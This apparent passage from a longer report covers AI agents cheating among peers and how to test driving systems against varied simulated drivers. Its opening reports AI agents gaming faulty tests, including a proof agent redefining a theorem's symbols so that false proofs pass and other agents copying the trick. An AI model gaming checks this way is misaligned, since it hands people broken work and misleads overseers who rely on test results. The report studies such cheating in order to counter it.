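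These experiments used only programming problems with a faulty test, and most began with a planted cheat. In a DeepMind experiment with 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, the first cheat arose on its own. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. Tbreak reports that the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing the false proofs or warning others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

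This kind of influence is harder to measure outside an experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a message board. But they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Remedies and their costs

Conditional cooperation protects an agent from exploitation, but the agent needs a way to identify defectors and respond to them. Tewolde and colleagues compared several arrangements on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

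| Arrangement | What it requires | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single game | Nothing | 0.07 |
| Repeated games | The same partner each time | 0.59 |
| Reputation | A record of a new partner's past behaviour | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Mediation | A trusted third party that can play for both sides | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Payments that the players can't avoid | 0.80 |

Contracts worked best, though somebody has to enforce them. Repeated interaction with the same partner worked fairly well and needs no central authority. Agents that meet a new partner every time have to rely on reputation, which worked much less well, and giving the models a more detailed history lowered the payoff further.

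Conditional cooperation is also the wrong response when the rule protects someone outside the group. When an agent stops doing favours for a defector, the defector bears the loss. But a coding agent that cheats because its teammate did harms the person who wanted working code, just as a driver who follows others past a stopped school bus endangers the children. Developers should therefore let an agent adjust its generosity towards a partner to that partner's behaviour, but have it follow rules that protect others however the partner behaves.

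Enforcement can single out the offender, but another agent has to spend resources on it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents contribute tokens to a common pool, which grew by 60% before they shared it equally. Agents who joined an enforcing group could spend one token to take three from another member. If six members contribute all 20 of their tokens, the seventh gains about 15 tokens by contributing nothing. The others need to spend six tokens in total to cancel that gain, and each would prefer someone else to spend them. Groups of some models kept contributions high almost entirely through rewards, but few agents in those groups were free-riding, so this doesn't show that the others would have spent tokens to punish a persistent offender. In groups of o1-mini, an early reasoning model, agents contributed only about 5 of their 20 tokens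 on average.

Agents can also write the rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in a version of GovSim proposed laws as short programs and voted on them, and the simulation enforced those that passed. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75.0% with them, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the share was only 2.5% even with laws. Agents often proposed removing a member but rarely voted for it. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the share to 15%, but this improvement was not significant either. Borah's results show how badly a group can fare when one member has too much power.

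To counter cheating, Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Hidden tests take more work to write and can be faulty. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody tried it in these experiments, and it would leave honest agents with less evidence of what went wrong.

The remaining option is to train agents to keep certain rules whatever their peers do, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in these tests. Such an agent may be replaced by one that cheats, because its correct code fails the faulty test and a company would keep whichever agents get the most work accepted. Firmness is also a drawback where the rule is only a convention. An agent that insisted on its own letter in the naming game would fail to coordinate with the others or, in a population as easily swayed as the one that needed only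 2%, make them all switch to its choice.

A developer therefore has to decide which rules should be firm and check that the agent follows them even when others don't. If an agent never cheats when working alone, the developer should give it the same task with one, several and then nearly all of its teammates cheating, much as a driving system needs testing among different populations of drivers. The developer should record both whether the agent stays honest and how its score changes, because a system that keeps penalising honest work will tend to end up with agents that cheat.

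## Testing a driving system against simulated people

A developer can test how a software agent behaves among cheats by giving it teammates that cheat. But developers can't safely test a driverless car by having it stop in front of distracted drivers on a public road, so they use simulated drivers. If the simulated drivers are more alert or patient than real ones, a dangerous car can pass the test.

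### Why recorded traffic misleads

The simplest method is log replay. The developer takes a recording of real traffic and replaces the car that made it with the system being tested, while everyone else moves exactly as they did in the recording. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video, because the surrounding traffic does not react to what the car does.

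Suppose that in the recording, the car drove on at an amber light and another driver followed 20 metres behind, both at 15 m/s (34 mph). In the replay, the tested system stops instead, braking at 5 m/s². The follower repeats its recorded motion, so it hits the car 2.8 seconds later at a closing speed of 32 mph. A real driver would probably have braked, so this crash is false. The developer could ignore all replayed crashes from behind, but would then miss any that would also have happened with a real driver.

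*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 situations in which a tested car takes a different path from the recorded one. When the researchers replayed the other vehicles' recorded movements, at least one vehicle collided with the car in 83% of them. The researchers chose situations where others would need to respond, so the figure doesn't measure how often replay fails in ordinary driving.

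In a reactive simulation, the other road users respond to the tested system. The developer then has to decide how they respond.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Martin Treiber and colleagues published in 2000. It calculates a follower's acceleration as

a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

where v is the follower's speed, v₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and a its maximum acceleration. The gap it wants is

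s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the gap when standing still, T the preferred time gap, Δv how much faster the follower is going than the car ahead, and b a comfortable braking rate. On an empty road, the follower speeds up until it reaches v₀. If the gap is smaller than s*, it brakes.

In the amber-light example, let v₀ be 20 m/s, s₀ 2 metres, T 1 second, and a and b both 2 m/s². At first the follower's acceleration is almost zero. One second after the tested car starts to brake, it has slowed to 10 m/s, the follower is travelling at about 13.5 m/s, and the gap is about 18 metres. The follower's desired gap is now 2 + 13.5 + 13.5 × 3.5 / 4, or 27.3 metres, so its acceleration is 2 × (1 − 0.21 − 2.30), or about −3 m/s². Its braking peaks at about 4.4 m/s², and it stops about 2 metres behind the tested car.

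Now suppose the follower is looking at a phone for the first two seconds and keeps going at 15 m/s. By the time it responds, the gap is 10 metres and closing at 10 m/s. The formula gives a required braking rate of 58 m/s², roughly seven times what a car can manage. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it hits the stationary car at 11 mph.

| Simulated follower | What it does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
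| Replayed from the recording | Keeps going at 15 m/s | False crash at 32 mph |
| IDM, attentive | Brakes at up to 4.4 m/s² | Stops two metres behind |
| IDM, two seconds late, braking limited to 8 m/s² | Brakes as hard as it can | Crash at 11 mph |
| IDM, two seconds late, no limit on braking | Brakes at up to 58 m/s² | Stops in time, which hides a real crash |

The standard IDM has no reaction delay, so a developer who uses it unchanged would test only against the attentive follower. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites work by Hagedorn and colleagues, who replaced IDM traffic with learned drivers and found that IDM had made planning programs look better than they were. Performance fell more for some programs than for others, which changed their ranking.

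IDM drivers can also be worse than real ones. In complex traffic they react late and collide with the tested car more often than learned drivers do, according to *nuPlan-R* (2025). *REINS* (2026) replayed recorded highway traffic but switched vehicles near the tested car to IDM once they began to interact with it. The collision rate rose from 6.12% to 6.94% for the paper's own planner and from 12.78% to 15.36% for a competing one. Both planners looked safer under replay alone, so a developer can't assume that replay always exaggerates the danger.

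### Learned drivers and the realism score

Learned models can capture habits of road users that nobody has written as a formula. One such model, SMART, divides recorded movement into half-second pieces and learns to predict each road user's next piece, much as a language model predicts the next word.

Since 2023, researchers have compared such models in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. As Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains, entrants receive one second of recorded traffic with a map and produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Waymo then uses those versions to estimate how probable the recorded outcome was. If a car's speed at a given moment falls in the same band as its recorded speed in 24 of the 32 versions, the likelihood for speed at that moment is about 0.75. Waymo does the same for other features, such as acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions and running red lights,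 and takes a weighted average.

The leading models are almost tied. In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) report that their own model came first with 0.7867, and the next two scored 0.7861 and 0.7856. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that rule-based traffic from the simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the test. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, but according to its *Challenges*, the leaderboards remain open.

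Ahmadi and colleagues trained their model using the realism score as the reward, and they acknowledge that the scores may have levelled off partly because the measure is inadequate. Cornelisse tested the score in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. Collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score, and labelling errors create many false instances of both in the recordings. In a sample of 5,000 scenarios, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse then scored an imaginary driver that copied the recorded people exactly but never crashed or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

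The challenge has a more serious weakness for testing a car that surprises people. Zhang and colleagues point out that each entrant's model controls the driverless car as well as everyone around it. The simulated follower never has to respond to a move the model didn't choose, so a high score doesn't show that it would respond plausibly to an unexpected stop. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART had the highest realism score of the models compared, 0.755, but collided more often than drivers that had learned mainly by practising among copies of themselves.

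Learned drivers may also drift or become passive over a six-second run. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses this to explain why replayed traffic was sometimes nearly as good as learned drivers for training a planner. A mix of half reactive and half replayed vehicles gave the most robust results.

### Concentrating on rare dangerous encounters

Even a realistic simulation is an inefficient way to measure crash risk if the simulated drivers crash as rarely as real ones. Of two 2023 studies from the University of Michigan, the first addressed realism and the second addressed inefficiency.

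In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Xintao Yan, Henry Liu and colleagues built simulated traffic that reproduced the real rate and types of crashes at a roundabout in Ann Arbor. Models trained on ordinary driving tend to produce far too many collisions because their small errors add up. The researchers added a component that checks whether each predicted movement would lead to a collision. If it would, the component usually corrects the movement, but it lets a small share of collisions go ahead. The researchers set that share so that the simulated crash rate matched the real one.

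In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Shuo Feng, Liu and colleagues made dangerous encounters more common without distorting the estimated crash rate. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those cases. The car then crashes once per million encounters, so it takes about 100 million encounters to observe 100 crashes. If the simulated drivers instead cut in dangerously once in ten encounters, about 100,000 encounters are enough to observe the same number. Each crash is counted as a thousandth of a crash, because the dangerous cut-ins are a thousand times too common. The estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 100,000, which is still one per million.

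The hard part is deciding which simulated driver should do something dangerous, and when. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to decide this. Nearly every moment of ordinary driving is irrelevant to crashes, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real car running the driving system Autoware on two test tracks, where it responded to simulated vehicles as if they were on the road with it. They measured the car's crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than they could have through ordinary driving.

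Liu's group has since turned this approach into a test of whole trips, in which Autoware.Universe crashed far more often than human drivers do. In 2025 the group also released TeraSim, an open-source simulator for finding unsafe events that developers haven't thought of.

The sped-up test still needs good data on people. If drivers in a new city cut in dangerously twice as often as the developer assumed, the true crash rate from cut-ins is twice the estimate, however many encounters the developer simulates. If the model of ordinary traffic contains no following drivers who look away for two seconds, making rare behaviour more common won't add them to the test.

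### Reference drivers

A crash rate doesn't show whether a good driver could have avoided the crashes, so developers and regulators put a reference driver, a computer model of a careful human driver, through the same conflicts as the tested system.

The guidance in UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping includes a simple model of a human driver. When another car starts to cut in, the model driver recognises the risk once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes harder over 0.6 seconds until the deceleration reaches 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the car cutting in is 20 km/h (12 mph) slower, the driver needs a gap of about 10 metres to avoid hitting it. The guidance uses the model to separate collisions that an automated system should prevent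 from those it can't reasonably be expected to prevent. The model driver is always attentive, reacts in the same time whatever the circumstances, and never steers out of the way.

Waymo's earlier model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver with their eyes on the conflict. It predicts when that driver would respond from how surprising the other vehicle's movements are. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years of records in Chandler, Arizona. They simulated 16 conflicts with either Waymo's system or NIEON in place of the driver who had to respond. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the crashes, compared with 10 for NIEON. They estimated that Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for NIEON.

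Scanlon and colleagues note that no human driver is as consistently attentive as NIEON, so this is a demanding comparison. But a difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be due to chance, and the crashes all came from a single suburban area.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. ReD chooses whether to respond by braking, steering or both. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) explain the underlying model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The simulated driver keeps predicting what the other vehicle will do and compares its own plan with the outcomes it prefers, such as making progress without a collision. As the plan begins to look worse, a measure of surprise builds up. When this reaches a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan.

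In one simulated case, the driver is travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds behind another car, when that car brakes hard. The driver takes 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 to perceive the braking, 0.6 for the surprise to build up and 0.2 to move from one pedal to the other.

The model also reproduces human failures. Schumann and colleagues compared it with people in a driving simulator who met an oncoming car drifting into their lane. When the car came straight at them at a shallow angle, most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. The researchers think this happened partly because the driver expected the other car to return to its lane. In the model, the simulated driver expects others to follow norms, such as keeping to their lane and yielding, until they visibly break them. The researchers wrote these norms separately for each scenario, so a developer who uses the model in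 a new city has to decide which norms drivers there expect others to follow.

### Conflicts the car provokes

A system can respond better than a reference driver in every conflict and still crash more often if it gets into more conflicts. Crashes per mile equal conflicts per mile multiplied by the share of conflicts that end in a crash. In Scanlon and colleagues' simulations, that share was 25% for Waymo's system and 37.5% for the attentive driver, so the system would crash more often if it got into more than one and a half times as many conflicts per mile as the driver. Waymo's low crash rates on real roads suggest that it doesn't, but the simulations can't show this because each one starts with the conflict already under way.

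Waymo's wider programme of collision-avoidance tests has the same limit. It covers conflicts "initiated by other road users", according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026). A car that stops needlessly in front of a close follower initiates the conflict itself, and the follower has to respond. Waymo says that ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts, which would help. However, Schumann and colleagues assumed in their tests that the other vehicle doesn't react to the modelled driver, so those tests don't cover how the driver's actions affect the person behind.

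A developer could instead put the reference driver in the car behind and the tested system in the car in front. If a careful driver following at a normal distance can't avoid a collision when the system stops, the stop is dangerous, whoever would be legally responsible. The developer should also count how often the system makes the reference driver brake hard, and compare that with the count when a human drives the front car on the same trips.

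### Varying the population

A simulated driver who follows carefully represents only one kind of driver. Aviation engineers test collision-avoidance equipment with simulated pilots who respond slowly or not at all, and the Melting Pot benchmark tests software agents among unfamiliar ones. The developer of a driving system should vary at least how closely simulated drivers follow, how quickly they react, how readily they yield and how often they break rules.

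In the amber-light example, both cars start at 15 m/s, and the follower brakes at 8 m/s² once it reacts. The table gives the longest reaction delay that still avoids a crash.

| Gap to the follower | Tested car brakes at 5 m/s² | Tested car brakes at 3 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 metres | 1.2 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 15 metres | 1.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 20 metres | 1.9 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
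| 30 metres | 2.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

Schumann and colleagues' simulated driver responds in about a second at short gaps, so by this calculation it would avoid a crash in every row, and a test with that follower alone would give both versions of the car a perfect score. Varying the delay shows that gentler braking lets the car avoid being hit by followers who react almost a second later. However, the car then needs 37.5 metres to stop instead of 22.5, so it has to start braking earlier.

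The table also separates the car's behaviour from the habits of a particular town. To estimate the risk in a town, the developer needs to know what share of its drivers fall outside the safe range. Where people usually leave a gap of 10 metres, a driver who takes a second and a half to react will hit the car that brakes harder, but the same driver would be safe where people leave 20 metres. An average score over both towns would hide this difference.

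The other habits need their own ranges. For merging, the developer can report how far the share of simulated drivers who yield can fall before the car starts crashing or forcing others to brake hard. For rule-breaking, they can raise the share of drivers who run red lights or turn left ahead of oncoming traffic. They should also test habits in combination, because following closely and reacting late are more dangerous together than either would suggest alone.

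In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built simulated drivers that a developer can adjust separately for safety, speed, acceleration and keeping to the road. Speed and acceleration were the easiest to control. Their theory predicts that safety is harder to control because collisions and near misses are rare in recorded driving. In exchange for this control, the simulated drivers are less realistic than the leading models by Waymo's score.

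### Published tests with more than one kind of traffic

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested planning programs among eight kinds of traffic in 1,000 busy situations. A planner scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on comfort and position in the lane. The table shows three planners in five of the eight kinds of traffic.

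| Surrounding traffic | Rule-based planner | Learned planner | Hybrid of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replayed from recordings | 20.6 | 38.8 | 41.7 |
| IDM drivers | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| Cautious learned drivers | 16.5 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| Aggressive learned drivers | 34.0 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Drivers like those the learned planner trained with | 29.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |

The learned planner beat the hybrid only among the kind of drivers it had trained with, which supports the researchers' conclusion that it had adapted too closely to them. All three planners did better among aggressive drivers than among cautious ones. Cautious drivers may have held up the tested car so that it didn't reach its goal, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. Any collision ends the run, so a car hit from behind scores zero, as does one stuck in traffic. A developer studying surprise would need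 to count those crashes separately.

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) report where a system's behaviour changes instead of averaging over situations. They vary one factor at a time, such as the width of a gap between parked cars or the time between oncoming cars at a left turn. At each value, they measure how often the system attempts the manoeuvre and how often it completes it without contact. Each rate has a boundary, which is the value at which it crosses one half. Between the two boundaries, the system usually attempts the manoeuvre but can't complete it reliably without contact.

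Bulat and colleagues compared the results with a common driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. When parked cars blocked the road, a system that pushed through and hit them averaged 52.2. Three systems that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6, because they hadn't finished the route. They therefore introduced a measure that credits a system for passing cleanly when it can and stopping when it can't. On this measure, a system that always stops gets 0.5. The best learned system got 0.60, and a rule-based one got 0.74.

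Systems that reliably stopped when parked cars blocked the way still rarely waited for a safe gap in oncoming traffic. A developer therefore can't infer how a system will behave around people from how it behaves around obstacles.

### Data from another place and time

Simulated people behave like the people in the recordings used to train them. The Waymo recordings used in the Sim Agents Challenge, first released in 2021, come from six American cities. A model trained on them may represent a San Francisco driver fairly well, but the recordings include no examples of drivers merging in Wuhan. The Michigan crash rates come from one roundabout, where drivers' habits may change after a new road layout or a police campaign.

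A developer can check for this by recording traffic in the new city and comparing following distances, reaction times and yielding with those of the simulated population. For habits too rare to appear in the recordings, the developer should test a wider range of behaviour and treat the estimated crash rate as provisional.

People also behave differently once they have encountered the system. In one of the simulator studies that Schumann and colleagues used, each participant went through three conflicts in which another car failed to yield. Response times and collision rates changed significantly after the first conflict, apparently because people had begun to expect trouble. The researchers kept only the first responses, which makes sense for modelling a surprised driver. But someone who drives behind robotaxis every day is more like a participant in a later trial. They may leave more room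 because they expect sudden stops, or cut in because they have learned that the car will brake.

Recordings from before the launch can't show how people will change their behaviour around the cars, and recordings from a small fleet may not show what people will do when the fleet is large. The developer can prepare by simulating several possible changes, including drivers behind who expect every car to stop at amber and pedestrians who step out because they expect every car to yield. After launch, the developer should keep measuring how people behave around its cars and compare this with the range of behaviour it simulated. If drivers start following 10 metres behind instead of 20, the table for the amber light is still correct, but more of the drivers behind the car will react too late to avoid hitting it.
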